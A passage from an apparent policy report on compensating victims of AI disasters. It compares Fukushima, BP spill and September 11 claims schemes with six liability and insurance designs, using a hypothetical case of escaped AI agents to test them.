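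The ADR Center had received 32,426 applications by the same date. Of these, 25,124 ended in full settlement, applicants withdrew 3,768, and mediators abandoned 2,792. The settlements were worth about ¥367 billion, or 3% of everything TEPCO had paid. The Center also influenced payments outside these settlements, because the committee later applied some of the Center's standards to everyone.

TEPCO had also received about 226,000 more claims from individuals than it had paid. Feldman noticed a similar gap in 2015 and could not tell how many of the unpaid claims were pending, how many TEPCO had rejected, and how many involved offers that victims had turned down. A company that judges claims against itself should publish those three numbers separately.

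### Late claims and treated water

Japanese law originally gave victims three years to claim after they learned of their loss and who was responsible. Parliament extended this to ten years in December 2013. For the earliest losses, the longer period ended in 2021.

TEPCO says it won't reject claims simply because they are late, and will consider each victim's circumstances. That has helped many people, but it is a promise by the company, not a right. Half of the ADR Center's applications in 2025 came from people who had never applied before, which shows why the promise is needed.

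According to TEPCO's report to the committee, 572 of the roughly 160,000 evacuees who could claim for distress under the earlier guidelines had not done so by May 2026. Some intended to claim, and TEPCO was still asking others. The remaining 343 did not want to claim, could not be traced or avoided contact with the company. Reaching almost everyone is impressive, but it took 15 years and a claims department that once employed about 10,000 people and still has 2,350.

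Businesses have also claimed for losses from the treated water released since August 2023. By late May 2026, TEPCO had made about 1,100 payments worth ¥91 billion, mostly for losses caused by foreign import restrictions, according to its *ALPS処理水放出に関する賠償の取り組み状況* (2026). The average payment was about ¥83 million, so the claimants were mainly companies with accounts and export records, whose losses are simpler to prove than an evacuee's distress.

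### Would the courts have done better?

Katsumi Chiba, a former Supreme Court justice, defended the system in a written opinion for the court. He argued that without the guidelines and TEPCO's direct payments, lawsuits would have overwhelmed Japan's judges. He said standard sums had made a fair and quick solution possible, and he called the result a great success.

He was surely right about the courts' capacity. Japanese district courts receive roughly 140,000 ordinary civil suits a year. One suit from each evacuee would have more than doubled their caseload for a year, even without suits from farmers or residents of the voluntary area. TEPCO, by contrast, had handled almost 2.4 million claims by early 2015 and paid close to ¥5 trillion. Feldman calls it an impressive feat to have created an administration that could do this, and is surprised that it attracted so little criticism.

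Chiba also warned that if judges rejected the standard sums, people who had already settled would feel cheated and sue in huge numbers, and the whole process would have to start over. Yoshimura replied that the guidelines existed to help victims quickly, not to protect the courts from lawsuits, and that everyone had expected judges to correct the guidelines.

Later events supported Yoshimura's view. The courts did award more, the committee raised its sums, and TEPCO paid most people the difference after they filled in a form. The ADR Center received fewer applications from 2022 to 2025 combined than in 2014 alone. Standard sums and lawsuits worked well together because a few thousand plaintiffs could test the sums in court for everyone else.

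The defence of TEPCO's system also compares it only with a much slower one in which every victim goes to court. A better comparison is with the same system, but with mediators' proposals binding on TEPCO. Namie's residents would then have received ¥1.2 million each soon after the Center's 2014 proposal. Instead, they waited until 2023, when the fifth supplement entitled most of them to between ¥1.3 million and ¥2.8 million.

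## Building a claims process for AI harms

After the Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan had to design its claims system while evacuees were living in shelters. A government preparing for an AI disaster can write the claim forms, appoint the people in charge and publish standard compensation amounts in advance. It must also decide whether the liable developer, an administrator paid by the developer, or a public agency will judge the claims.

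### Who should judge the claims

The American lawyer Kenneth Feinberg ran two large compensation funds that differed on this point. The Attorney General appointed him to run the public fund for victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of April 2010, he ran a fund that drew on $20 billion from BP, which had operated its own claims desk for the first four months. Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, in *Final Report*, describe the public fund. BDO Consulting's *Independent Evaluation of the Gulf Coast Claims Facility* (2012), an audit for the Justice Department, covers the spill:

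| | BP's own desk | BP fund | September 11 fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | BP's contractors, with BP reviewing | An administrator whom BP paid | An official whom the Attorney General appointed |
| Started | 13 days after the explosion | 4 months after | 14 weeks after the attacks |
| Claimants paid | Over 30,000 | Over 220,000 | 5,560 |
| Total paid | $0.4 billion | $6.2 billion | $7.0 billion |
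| Right to sue | Claimants kept it | Claimants gave it up for a final payment | Claimants gave it up when they applied |

BP's own claims desk was the fastest, but it paid only people and businesses in the fishing industry. Hotels and restaurants could submit claims, but the desk never processed them.

Feinberg decided claims on the BP fund independently, but in February 2011 a federal judge found that he was not completely "neutral" or independent from BP, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Claims Fund Chief Feinberg Not Independent of BP* (2011). Claimants' lawyers wanted him to disclose that BP was paying his firm $850,000 a month, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf oil spill* reports. The judge told him to stop calling himself neutral and to tell claimants they had a right to a lawyer. BDO Consulting saw no pattern of the fund bending its rules to save BP money, but claimants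 had no way to check this themselves.

The September 11 fund drew claims from 97% of the families who had lost someone. Feinberg and colleagues attribute this to the fund's personal contact with claimants, hearings and predictable awards. They also admit that lawsuits were slow and uncertain, and Congress had limited the airlines' liability. The high participation is therefore only partly evidence that the fund was well designed.

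A public agency still seems the best choice for AI. Its main weakness is that a government paying for the backstop has a reason to keep awards low, so the agency's head should serve a fixed term and an industry levy should fund its budget. People outside government and industry should help set the standard sums, since the call for action in Miyazaki's volume criticizes unelected officials for devising nuclear compensation plans without full public participation. The developer could submit evidence but would have to accept the agency's awards, which would prevent a repeat of TEPCO's refusal in Namie.

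A permanent office of 30 people might cost $6 million a year. It would need contracts with larger firms for emergencies, because the BP fund's two main contractors had more than 3,400 people working on claims at their peak. The levy would pay for the office and these contracts even if no disaster ever happened.

### The first three weeks

The body that declares covered events should be separate from the claims office, which would otherwise decide its own workload. The declaring body could make a provisional declaration within 14 days, using facts that investigators can establish quickly, and a final one within 90 days. The provisional declaration would release emergency payments and bar the developer from deleting records.

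Suppose each of the 3,000 wholesalers in the earlier example receives $50,000 within three weeks. The payments total $150 million, which the developer's first $500 million of insurance could cover. If the event turns out not to qualify, the wholesalers keep the money and courts deduct it from any damages they win. The insurance policy would have to include these payments from the start, which would raise the premium slightly. Waiting to confirm that the event qualifies would save the insurer money, but it could put many of the wholesalers out of business.

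The BP fund's emergency payments required less paperwork than later claims, and recipients could still sue. The fund paid $2.5 billion in emergency payments to more than 169,000 claimants. It had promised to evaluate most claims within 24 hours but fell behind when over 475,000 arrived in about three months. BDO Consulting thinks the early promises probably added to complaints about delay. An AI claims office should promise payment within three weeks even if it hopes to pay within one.

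### Finding victims without a zone

The BP fund sorted claimants largely by postcode and type of business, and the September 11 fund covered people at three crash sites. Neither method would identify the victims of escaped agents. The best substitute is a list of every machine the agents entered, compiled by investigators from the developer's logs. Hosting companies could match the machines to their customers, and the claims office would write to those customers. If no developer has logs of the attack, the office would have to rely on security firms and victims' own reports.

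Some victims don't have access to the evidence of their loss. In the dosing-error case, a bereaved family may not know that software calculated the dose, and the hospital holds the record. A café whose card terminal failed needs the payment company's data to show how long the failure lasted. The claims office therefore needs the legal power to collect such records and contact the people they concern. Hospitals may resist, because the records could also support negligence claims against them. Lawmakers could ban that use, but victims would then lose evidence, so fining hospitals that withhold records seems fairer.

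Proof gets harder to find over time. In 2003, officials at the September 11 fund expected about 300 injury claims, according to the Department of Justice, but the fund paid 2,680. It reopened in 2011, and by the end of 2025 it had awarded more than $16.8 billion to over 71,000 claimants, according to the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). About 900 new claims still arrive each month. Many claimants struggle to prove where they were in 2001, so the fund is still asking employers which of their staff were at the sites. An AI claims office should list the people who may have been affected within the first month. After a pathogen release, the list should include everyone who may have caught it, even if they feel well.

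### Records that developers should keep

The Future of Life Institute's model bill doesn't require developers to keep any records. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. The dosing error lasted ten months, so under that rule the developer could have deleted the first four months of logs before anyone noticed it.

A compensation law should require at least these records:

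| Record | What it helps to prove | Keep for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, outputs and agents' commands, including those from internal tests | Which systems the agents entered and what they did there | 2 years |
| The model version and settings each business customer used, with dates | Whether a hospital was using the faulty version | 10 years |
| A copy of every model version in use, with its safety tests | Whether investigators can reproduce the fault | 10 years |
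| Staff warnings and the company's response | What the developer knew, and when | 10 years |

Storing the text is cheap. A developer that handles 10 terabytes a day would pay about $1.8 million a year to keep two years of it, at $20 a terabyte per month. The logs have the shortest limit because somebody could steal users' conversations, which is a bigger concern than the cost of storage. If a fault is discovered after three years, when the logs have been deleted, investigators could still rerun the old model.

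Each day, the developer should also give the claims office a digital fingerprint of its logs, which is a short code calculated from the files. The code reveals nothing about the conversations, but it no longer matches if anyone changes a single character in the logs. Escaped agents might try to alter the logs, so the developer should keep a copy on machines the agents cannot reach.

The developer would have to give investigators the relevant records within 72 hours of a provisional declaration. The office would tell each victim what the agents had done on that victim's systems and publish a report on the cause. It would withhold other people's conversations and any details that could help someone repeat the attack.

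### Standard sums or individual assessment

Individual assessment makes sense for large claims. If an accountant charges $20,000 to examine each wholesaler's losses, the total is $60 million, less than half a per cent of the $12.9 billion at stake. But suppose the agents also erased the family photographs of 200,000 households, and the scheme pays $500 for each loss. Compensation would total $100 million, while assessing every claim at $1,000 would cost $200 million. A standard sum is better for small claims like these, even though some families will get too little and others too much.

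The September 11 fund combined the two methods for deaths. It published how it estimated a family's financial loss, so relatives could work out roughly what they would receive before they applied. They could ask for a hearing if their circumstances were unusual. The law required the fund to decide each claim within 120 days. An AI claims office could treat the families of the 130 hospital patients the same way.

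Future losses are harder to standardise. The BP fund based its final offers on a business's losses in 2010, which it doubled to allow for later years. In November 2011 it began to quadruple them for shrimp and crab fishers, so a fisher who had lost $20,000 in 2010 could get $80,000 instead of $40,000, minus earlier payments. The fund mostly didn't apply its rule changes to people it had already paid or refused. It did invite 89,361 claimants it had refused to try again, by letter, but only 5.9% did. An AI claims office should recalculate old awards automatically whenever a standard sum rises. Insurers could then owe more on claims they thought they had finished paying.

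### Fraudulent claims written by AI

A fraudster can now use a chatbot to fake invoices, payslips and a letter from an employer in minutes. If a false claim costs $1 to write and the emergency payment is $50,000, fraud is profitable even when only one claim in 10,000 succeeds.

Before such tools existed, the BP fund received more than a million claims, from every American state and 39 foreign countries. It required many claimants farther from the coast to supply a document, written at the time, that linked their loss to the spill. Only 2.8% of the individuals and 11.3% of the businesses in this group could do so. Many of the others may have had no valid claim, but the rule was hard on honest people who worked for cash. The rule would offer little protection today, because a forger can put any date on a letter.

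The claims office should rely on records that the claimant didn't write for the claim, such as tax returns already on file, bank data and the list of machines the agents entered. These records would also help a wholesaler whose own accounts the agents had erased. Emergency payments could go only to bank accounts that existed before the attack. New businesses and people who earn cash would need an interview, which is slower and more expensive.

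The office shouldn't refuse a claim because it reads as if AI wrote it, since many honest claimants will use AI to fill in the form. It should also tell claimants promptly when it refers them to the police. The BP fund's managers told BDO Consulting that they should have done this from the start.

### Releases, appeals and access to court

In December 2010 the BP fund offered a quick final payment to claimants who had already received emergency money. Individuals could take $5,000 and businesses $25,000, within two weeks and without further documents, if they signed a release, a promise not to sue or pursue any other claim over the spill (Claims Journal, 2010). By August 2011 the fund had paid $1.2 billion on these terms (Insurance Journal, 2011).

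In the eight years after BP settled a class action in 2012, a court-supervised programme awarded more than $12 billion to over 130,000 claimants, and another 20,000 reached settlements worth roughly $5.1 billion, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order Regarding the Court Supervised Settlement Program* (2021). Together these sums were nearly three times what the fund had paid.

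People who took the quick payment had promised not to join any class action. Three fishing guides who had accepted $25,000 each later argued that the release was misleading. The judge disagreed because the form repeatedly warned that they were giving up their rights permanently. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order & Reasons As to BP’s Dispositive Motion as to Released Claims* (2017) quotes the form at length. Even with clear warnings, the guides couldn't know from the form what their claims would be worth in two years, and someone who has lost months of income may find a quick payment hard to refuse.

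An AI scheme should therefore pay emergency and standard sums without requiring claimants to sign a release, and let courts deduct those sums from any later damages. It could require a release for an individually assessed final payment, but only after a year has passed and the claimant has received free legal advice. Developers and insurers would face uncertainty for longer, which would probably raise premiums.

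The BP fund generally let claimants appeal to its own panel only if it had offered them more than $250,000. Claimants could also ask the US Coast Guard to review their cases, but by March 2011 it had reviewed 370 and sided with the fund every time, according to the fund's spokeswoman in Insurance Journal (2011). The September 11 fund offered hearings, but no court could review its awards.

An AI claims office should let every claimant appeal once to reviewers who don't report to the claims staff, and then go to court. If 10,000 people appealed and each review cost $1,000, the total would be $10 million. The developer could also appeal to a court, but it would have to pay the award in the meantime and might never recover an overpayment.

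### Victims in other countries

The American sailors who sued General Electric had also sued TEPCO in California in 2012, saying that radiation from Fukushima had made them ill. Under a nuclear treaty, only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear such cases, but the treaty did not take effect between the United States and Japan until 2015. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the treaty did not cover the earlier accident and let the suit continue.

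The sailors still lost. In 2019 a trial judge dismissed their claims against TEPCO out of respect for Japan's interest in handling compensation itself, and the appeals court agreed in May 2020. No American court decided whether radiation had harmed them. They could sue in Japan, but by then the ten-year limit for the earliest losses was less than a year away. Fukushima residents who sued General Electric in Massachusetts also failed in 2020, partly because they could claim from TEPCO in Japan.

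In both cases, the judges could point to a country where the accident had happened and where victims were already receiving compensation. If agents escape in California and erase records in 40 countries, no country is such an obvious choice. An international convention would have to settle at least these questions:

- **Which courts decide?** The developer's home courts could rule once on liability, while a claims office in each victim's country assessed the losses. Foreign victims might suspect those courts of protecting a valuable local company.
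- **How much is each loss worth?** *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* identifies different compensation standards as an obstacle to cross-border insurance. If awards depend only on earnings, the family of a patient who earned $6,000 a year gets a tenth as much as the family of one who earned $60,000. Adding an equal sum for each death would narrow the gap but raise the total.
- **Who is paid if the money runs short?** Every victim could receive the same percentage, but taxpayers who finance a backstop may want their own citizens to come first.
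- **Will other countries cooperate?** They would have to enforce awards against the developer's assets and let foreign investigators see its logs, which may contain state or commercial secrets.

Until governments agree, a national scheme could accept foreign victims whose countries offer the same in return. This would exclude victims in countries without a scheme, which would often be the poorest countries.

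### Signs that the scheme is failing

An audit at the end of a claims process comes too late for some victims. BDO Consulting's review of the BP fund led to $64 million in payments and offers for almost 7,300 claimants whom the fund had underpaid or wrongly refused. The fund had wrongly refused another 2,600, but their files lacked the figures needed to calculate a payment, and the fund concluded that a court order prevented it from contacting them. The most common mistake was using the wrong pay record. Staff could have caught that mistake much earlier by rechecking a random sample of claims every week.

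The law should make an AI claims office publish a few figures each month, and should order an outside review when they reach certain levels. The levels below are rough starting points:

| Warning sign | Level that triggers a review | Past experience |
|---|---|---|
| Low take-up | Under 80% of known victims have claimed after six months | 97% of bereaved families joined the September 11 fund |
| Many refusals | Over 30% of claimants | The BP fund refused about 60% |
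| Rising appeals | Over 10% of decisions, or twice the previous quarter's rate | The reopened September 11 fund held 655 appeal hearings in 2025 and made about 9,800 awards |
| Long waits | Over six months for a typical decision | About 15 months at the reopened fund, according to the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *VCF Monthly Report November 2025* (2025) |
| Higher awards in court | On average, 20% above the standard sums | Japan's committee took more than four years to respond |

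Some of these figures are ambiguous. A high refusal rate may reflect a wave of fraud, and a low appeal rate may mean that claimants have given up. Court awards are a better check on the standard sums, but only if some claimants sue. The scheme could pay for 20 test cases a year, brought by randomly chosen claimants who had rejected its offers. At $500,000 each, the cases would cost $10 million a year. If the courts awarded well above the standard sums, the office would have 90 days to raise those sums and pay the difference to everyone who had already accepted an offer.

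## Comparing complete designs on one worked disaster

The following disaster and its figures are hypothetical. AI agents running on one developer's model break into payment companies, hospitals and small businesses. Two million people and firms lose $100 billion, an average of $50,000 each. Injuries and damaged property, including erased records, account for $40 billion, and lost trade accounts for the other $60 billion.

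The developer is the one from the earlier examples, with $20 billion of reachable assets and a 1% yearly chance of disaster that a $300 million safety measure would halve.

### Six designs and their layers

1. **Existing law.** Victims must prove fault and have an even chance of doing so. They can claim only for injuries and damaged property. The developer's own assets are the only source of money.
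2. **Uncapped strict liability.** The developer owes the full $100 billion without proof of fault, much as under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, but does not have to insure. Its assets are again the only source of money.
3. **Industry pool.** Private insurance pays $500 million, other developers pay $19.5 billion over seven years, and the developer's assets supply $20 billion. Liability stops at $40 billion.
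4. **Japanese model.** The developer owes everything and has $500 million of insurance. The state advances the other $99.5 billion and gets it back in 40 equal yearly instalments. A quarter comes from the developer's profits and the rest from a charge on other developers and their customers. Taxpayers pay the interest, at 4%.
5. **State reinsurance.** The developer must hold $50 billion of liability cover. Its insurers bear the first $10 billion and a fifth of the remaining $40 billion. The state bears the other $32 billion and charges nothing for doing so. Liability has no cap, so the developer's assets are also available.
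6. **State indemnity.** The developer loses its $20 billion and the state pays the other $80 billion. In return the state charges a yearly fee equal to the average cost of its promise.

The last three designs provide money quickly, so each victim gets $10,000 in the first year, or $20 billion across all victims. Under the first two, bankruptcy and litigation take longer than a year. The figures leave out legal costs, which makes the designs that rely on courts look better than they should. They are also calculated as if insurers, the pool and the state know the true risk and charge accordingly, except where the state charges nothing.

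| Design | Victims get in the first year | Victims get in the end | Who bears the $100 billion | Developer's yearly gain from the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Nothing | $10 billion on average | Victims $90 billion, developer $10 billion | $100 million |
| Uncapped strict liability | Nothing | $20 billion | Victims $80 billion, developer $20 billion | $100 million |
| Industry pool | $3.3 billion | $40 billion | Victims $60 billion, developer $20 billion, other developers $19.5 billion, insurers $0.5 billion | $200 million |
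| Japanese model | $20 billion | $100 billion | Taxpayers $50 billion, other developers and customers $37 billion, developer $12 billion, insurers $0.5 billion (rounded, in today's money) | $64 million |
| State reinsurance | $20 billion | $70 billion | State $32 billion, victims $30 billion, developer $20 billion, insurers $18 billion | $190 million |
| State indemnity | $20 billion | $100 billion | State $80 billion, developer $20 billion | $500 million |

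The gain is before the measure's $300 million cost, so only state indemnity gets the developer to buy it.

### How the figures work

For the industry pool, the calculation is:

- **First year:** $0.5 billion of insurance plus a seventh of $19.5 billion makes $3.3 billion, or about $1,640 for each victim.
- **In the end:** $0.5 billion + $19.5 billion + $20 billion = $40 billion.
- **Gain from the measure:** the yearly chance falls by half a percentage point. That takes $2.5 million off the insurance premium, $97.5 million off the developer's payments to the pool and $100 million off the expected loss of its own assets. The total is $200 million.

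The $97.5 million depends on the pool charging dangerous members more. If members split each bill by revenue alone, a developer that went bankrupt would pay nothing towards its own disaster, and its gain from the measure would fall to about $103 million. With a government loan to the pool, victims could receive the pool's whole $19.5 billion in the first year.

The Japanese model needs one more step, because a payment in 40 years costs less than a payment now:

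- **Yearly repayment:** $99.5 billion ÷ 40 = $2.49 billion.
- **Value today:** at 4% interest, $1 a year for 40 years is worth $19.80 now, so the repayments are worth about $49.2 billion.
- **Taxpayers' share:** $99.5 billion − $49.2 billion = $50.3 billion, which they pay as interest.
- **Developer's share:** a quarter of $49.2 billion is $12.3 billion.
- **Gain from the measure:** half a per cent of $12.3 billion plus the $0.5 billion of insurance comes to $64 million.

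The developer is liable without limit under this design, but it keeps more than a third of its assets and has less reason to buy the measure than under existing law. The cost to taxpayers depends heavily on the interest rate. At 0.5%, closer to what Japan paid for years after the accident, they would bear about $10 billion instead of $50 billion. Copying the Japanese model would therefore cost a government much more at today's rates.

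Under state reinsurance, the measure saves $90 million in premiums on the insurers' $18 billion and $100 million on the developer's own assets. If the state also charged a risk-based premium for its $32 billion, the measure would save another $160 million. The developer would then gain $350 million in total and would buy the measure.

Victims recover everything under both the Japanese model and state indemnity, but the developer gains almost eight times as much from the measure under state indemnity. Most of the difference comes from charging before the disaster instead of afterwards.

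With the measure in place, the fair fee is $400 million a year, but ten years of fees would cover only 5% of the state's $80 billion bill. The state would break even on average over about two centuries. In practice, taxpayers would lend the money, as they do in Japan.

### Changing the assumptions

Three changes to the example produce very different payments. The table gives the share of losses that victims recover in the end:

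| Design | Developer with $500 million | Open-weight model, no solvent publisher | Loss of $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 0.25% on average | Nothing | 0.5% on average |
| Uncapped strict liability | 0.5% | Nothing | 1% |
| Industry pool | About 20% | Nothing, unless the pool covers outsiders | 2% |
| Japanese model | 100% | Nothing without a new law | 100%, if the state can borrow enough |
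| State reinsurance | About 50% | Nothing from liability cover | 3.5% |
| State indemnity | 100% | 100%, if the law covers models whose developers paid no fee | 100%, if the state can borrow enough |

The small developer would owe a state indemnity fee of $995 million a year, about twice its total assets, so it couldn't release the model. That is the right result if the model really has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. If the chance were one in 100,000, the fee would be about $1 million a year, and the same developer could afford to release the model.

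Trout (2025) contrasts two versions of a compulsory insurance rule with one fixed amount. The worse version makes many companies buy perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of accidents. Insurers would sell this cover, but would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The better version makes only a few leading developers buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. It also bars them from using a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because such an insurer would do little to correct the parent's optimism. This narrow rule is sensible for companies, but a small company with a dangerous model would escape it. It would be safer to base the requirement on a model's capabilities than on its developer's size.

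If an open-weight model with no solvent publisher causes the disaster, most of the designs fail because they rely on a liable party that can pay. The Japanese design has the same weakness, since the state's money passes through the responsible company. Only a fund that pays victims directly can compensate them, but it gives nobody a reason to be careful. A government would have to prevent this kind of disaster by controlling what developers publish.

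If the loss were $2 trillion, the private money in these designs would cover very little of it. The entire surplus of American property and casualty insurers would cover little more than half. Under state indemnity, the government would owe $1.98 trillion, about two-fifths of a year's federal revenue. Interest on that sum at 4% would be $79 billion a year.

An attack might not need to be 20 times as large to cause harm on that scale. Trout and colleagues estimate that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years, if insurers withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting AI and investors fled. The estimate is rough, since it is based partly on models of cyberattacks. Something similar happened on a smaller scale after 11 September 2001. Trout and colleagues put the deaths and destroyed property at about $56 billion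 in 2026 money and the total economic loss at about $150 billion, much of it because frightened people changed their behaviour. None of the six designs would compensate a worker who lost a job in such a slump.

Some harm can't be repaired with money. Suppose a pathogen kills 50,000 people. The original September 11 fund paid an average of about $2 million per death, and at that rate compensation would total about $100 billion. But American transport regulators value each life saved at more than $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worthwhile, which puts the harm at more than $650 billion. A developer whose insurance premium was based on expected payments would pay for less than a sixth of that harm.

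State indemnity has an advantage here because the state can base its fee on the harm instead of on what it expects to pay, as Trout proposed in 2024. He also hopes precautions against smaller catastrophes would reduce the risk of extinction, which is plausible where the causes are similar.

### Could a government set these designs up?

The supply of private insurance is the tightest limit. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover a frontier developer for a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the policy limit. He expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. The first layer of the industry pool is therefore realistic, though it could cost $30–50 million a year, while a 1% annual risk justifies only $5 million. The $18 billion that insurers would bear under state reinsurance isn't available today, and even at 6% it would cost the developer more than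 $1 billion a year.

Insurers have good reasons for the high prices. CSIS cites an assessment by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, which found that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability. Two of these failures are that insurers can't see how customers use AI and can't put a limit on the largest loss. The cost of false AI output and other failures has ranged from C$812 for Air Canada, after its chatbot invented a refund policy, to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement.

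Uncapped strict liability is probably the easiest new design to pass, because it costs the government almost nothing. The pending federal bills also focus on who can sue and for what. Compulsory insurance has some prominent supporters, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who according to CSIS wants governments to follow the nuclear model.

Governments usually provide money after a disaster. Britain created its terrorism reinsurer, Pool Re, in 1993 after bombs in London had driven insurers out of the market, and Congress passed its own programme after the 2001 attacks. Congress acted before any accident when it protected the nuclear industry, but only after power companies had refused to build reactors without protection. AI developers have built their models without such protection, so Congress faces less pressure from the industry to act early, and the industry has less reason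 to accept conditions in return.

The administrative work differs greatly between the designs. Two million claims are about twice as many as the BP oil spill fund received, but a prepared agency could probably pay each victim $10,000 within a year by using standard sums. Setting the fee for state indemnity would be much harder, and underestimating the risk tenfold would be enough to stop the developer from buying the measure.

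American constitutional law leaves some room to cap AI liability and fund compensation. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld the cap on nuclear liability, partly because victims got a reasonable substitute for their ordinary claims. An AI cap that left victims with 40% of their losses and no promise of further help would be easier to challenge. Congress can also promise money in advance, as it did with the terrorism programme's standing appropriation. In 2025 the Court upheld a telephone subsidy fund whose charges an agency sets under fairly broad instructions, which strengthens the case that a risk-based fee would be constitutional.

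It would be riskier to copy Japan, which made other nuclear operators contribute only after the Fukushima accident. In 1998 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made a company pay for the health care of miners it had employed decades earlier. After a disaster, Congress could probably charge AI developers on their future sales but not on their past ones. A pool set up before the disaster avoids this problem.

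Developers might move abroad to escape high charges, so the law should apply to whoever sells in the country. Shipping offers a precedent, since nearly all major oil ports require tankers to have liability insurance. According to CSIS, when American and European sanctions cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude in 2012, the ships could no longer unload and Iran's exports fell sharply. A developer that earns most of its revenue in the United States would likewise find it hard to give up that market.

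An AI model can cause harm before anybody sells it, so charging a fee only at sale could be too late. Trout's proposed indemnity fee applies to each training run, but a developer could avoid it by training abroad. The state should charge the fee when the model is trained or when it enters the market, whichever comes first.

A country could enact uncapped strict liability within a year or two, but it would do little for victims by itself. An industry pool is feasible within a few years, because it needs only a small private layer and a few companies that agree or are compelled to join. State reinsurance would have to start with far less private money than in the example. State indemnity gives the best results in theory but requires the most from a government. The Japanese model is a poor design to choose in advance, but it is probably what a government would improvise if a large developer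 failed and no other scheme existed.

### The case for regulation and the courts

Five of the six compensation designs fail to get the $300 million measure adopted, but a regulator could require it directly. Society would gain $200 million a year, less the cost of inspection, and nobody would have to price the risk, find $50 billion of cover or decide which victims qualify.

Economic theory also gives regulation some support. In 1984 Shavell compared it with liability on four points. Regulation does better when companies can't pay for the harm they cause or may never be sued. Both conditions are likely in an AI catastrophe. Liability does better when companies know more about the risk than officials do, and it is cheaper to run because courts act only after harm occurs. But the cost advantage is small when there are only a few developers to inspect, so the main argument left for liability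 is that developers know more about the risk.

Fukushima points the same way, since an expected regulatory review seems to have influenced TEPCO's engineers more than the company's unlimited liability did.

Full compensation from taxpayers may also be unfair. A business that loses $50,000 in an earthquake or an ordinary cyberattack usually gets only what its own insurance pays, and it isn't obvious why taxpayers should cover the whole loss if the attacker was an AI agent. A government could instead improve general disaster relief and cyber insurance for everyone, and leave claims against careless developers to the courts.

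This argument is serious, but it depends on officials knowing which measures to require. Japan's ministry never ordered TEPCO to protect the plant against the large tsunami that the government's own experts had warned about. Trout notes that almost all the relevant AI expertise is inside the industry. Regulators also need the power to act on what they know. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have required officials to convince a court before blocking a model. Stanciuc reports that safety advocates thought this would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

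Even with the measure in place, regulation leaves about a one in ten chance of the disaster happening within 20 years, and victims of a developer that had followed the rules might get nothing in court. Better disaster relief would help them, but taxpayers would pay for it instead of the companies that profited from the risk. Regulation is therefore a strong alternative to liability for preventing known dangers, but it is a poor substitute for a compensation scheme.

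### Which designs work well with safety rules?

A safety rule works only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. Under existing law or uncapped strict liability, the developer saves $200 million a year by skipping the measure, because it avoids the $300 million cost and gives up only a $100 million gain. If inspectors catch the developer half the time, the fine has to exceed $400 million. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The power to take a model off the market would deter much more, since a developer with $8 billion in annual sales would lose about $22 million in revenue each day.

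| Design | Yearly temptation to skip the measure | Fine needed if inspectors catch half of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | $200 million | $400 million |
| Uncapped strict liability | $200 million | $400 million |
| Industry pool | $100 million | $200 million |
| Japanese model | $236 million | $472 million |
| State reinsurance | $110 million | $220 million |
| State indemnity | None | None |

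State indemnity and safety rules work well together. The fee gives the developer a reason to obey the rules, and the rules protect the public if the agency has set the fee too low. The inspector's findings can help both to set the fee and to enforce the rules.

An industry pool also works well with a regulator. Its members have money at risk and understand the technology, while the regulator can punish a member that ignores the pool's inspectors. Lawmakers may see a good private inspector as a reason not to fund a public one. Trout accepts this risk but points out that private standards can lead to public ones. American car insurers, for example, lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory.

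State reinsurance needs strict rules if the state provides it for free, and so does any fund that charges a flat rate. Trout thinks flat-rate funds, such as the American oil spill fund, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel, do the least to encourage care. He considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

The Japanese model creates a conflict of interest because Japan's repayment plan depends partly on TEPCO restarting reactors. A government that needed a failed AI developer's profits to repay $99.5 billion would have a similar reason to approve the developer's next AI model. The safety regulator would therefore have to be independent of the ministry collecting the money.

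Some proposals offer developers protection from liability in return for meeting a safety standard. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a liability cap could encourage companies to have their safety practices certified. The cap would appeal only to a developer with enough money to pay damages above it.

An Ohio bill goes further, according to CSIS, by making a licensed inspector's approval create a presumption that the developer wasn't liable for the kind of harm the inspector had checked for. Victims could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, or that the developer had misled the inspector or hidden a serious risk. In the worked disaster, an approved developer that had simply overlooked the danger would owe nothing. Trout and colleagues warn against replacing liability insurance with blanket immunity for certified companies. A lower premium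 or fee is a better reward for passing an inspection, because victims keep their claims if the inspector was wrong.
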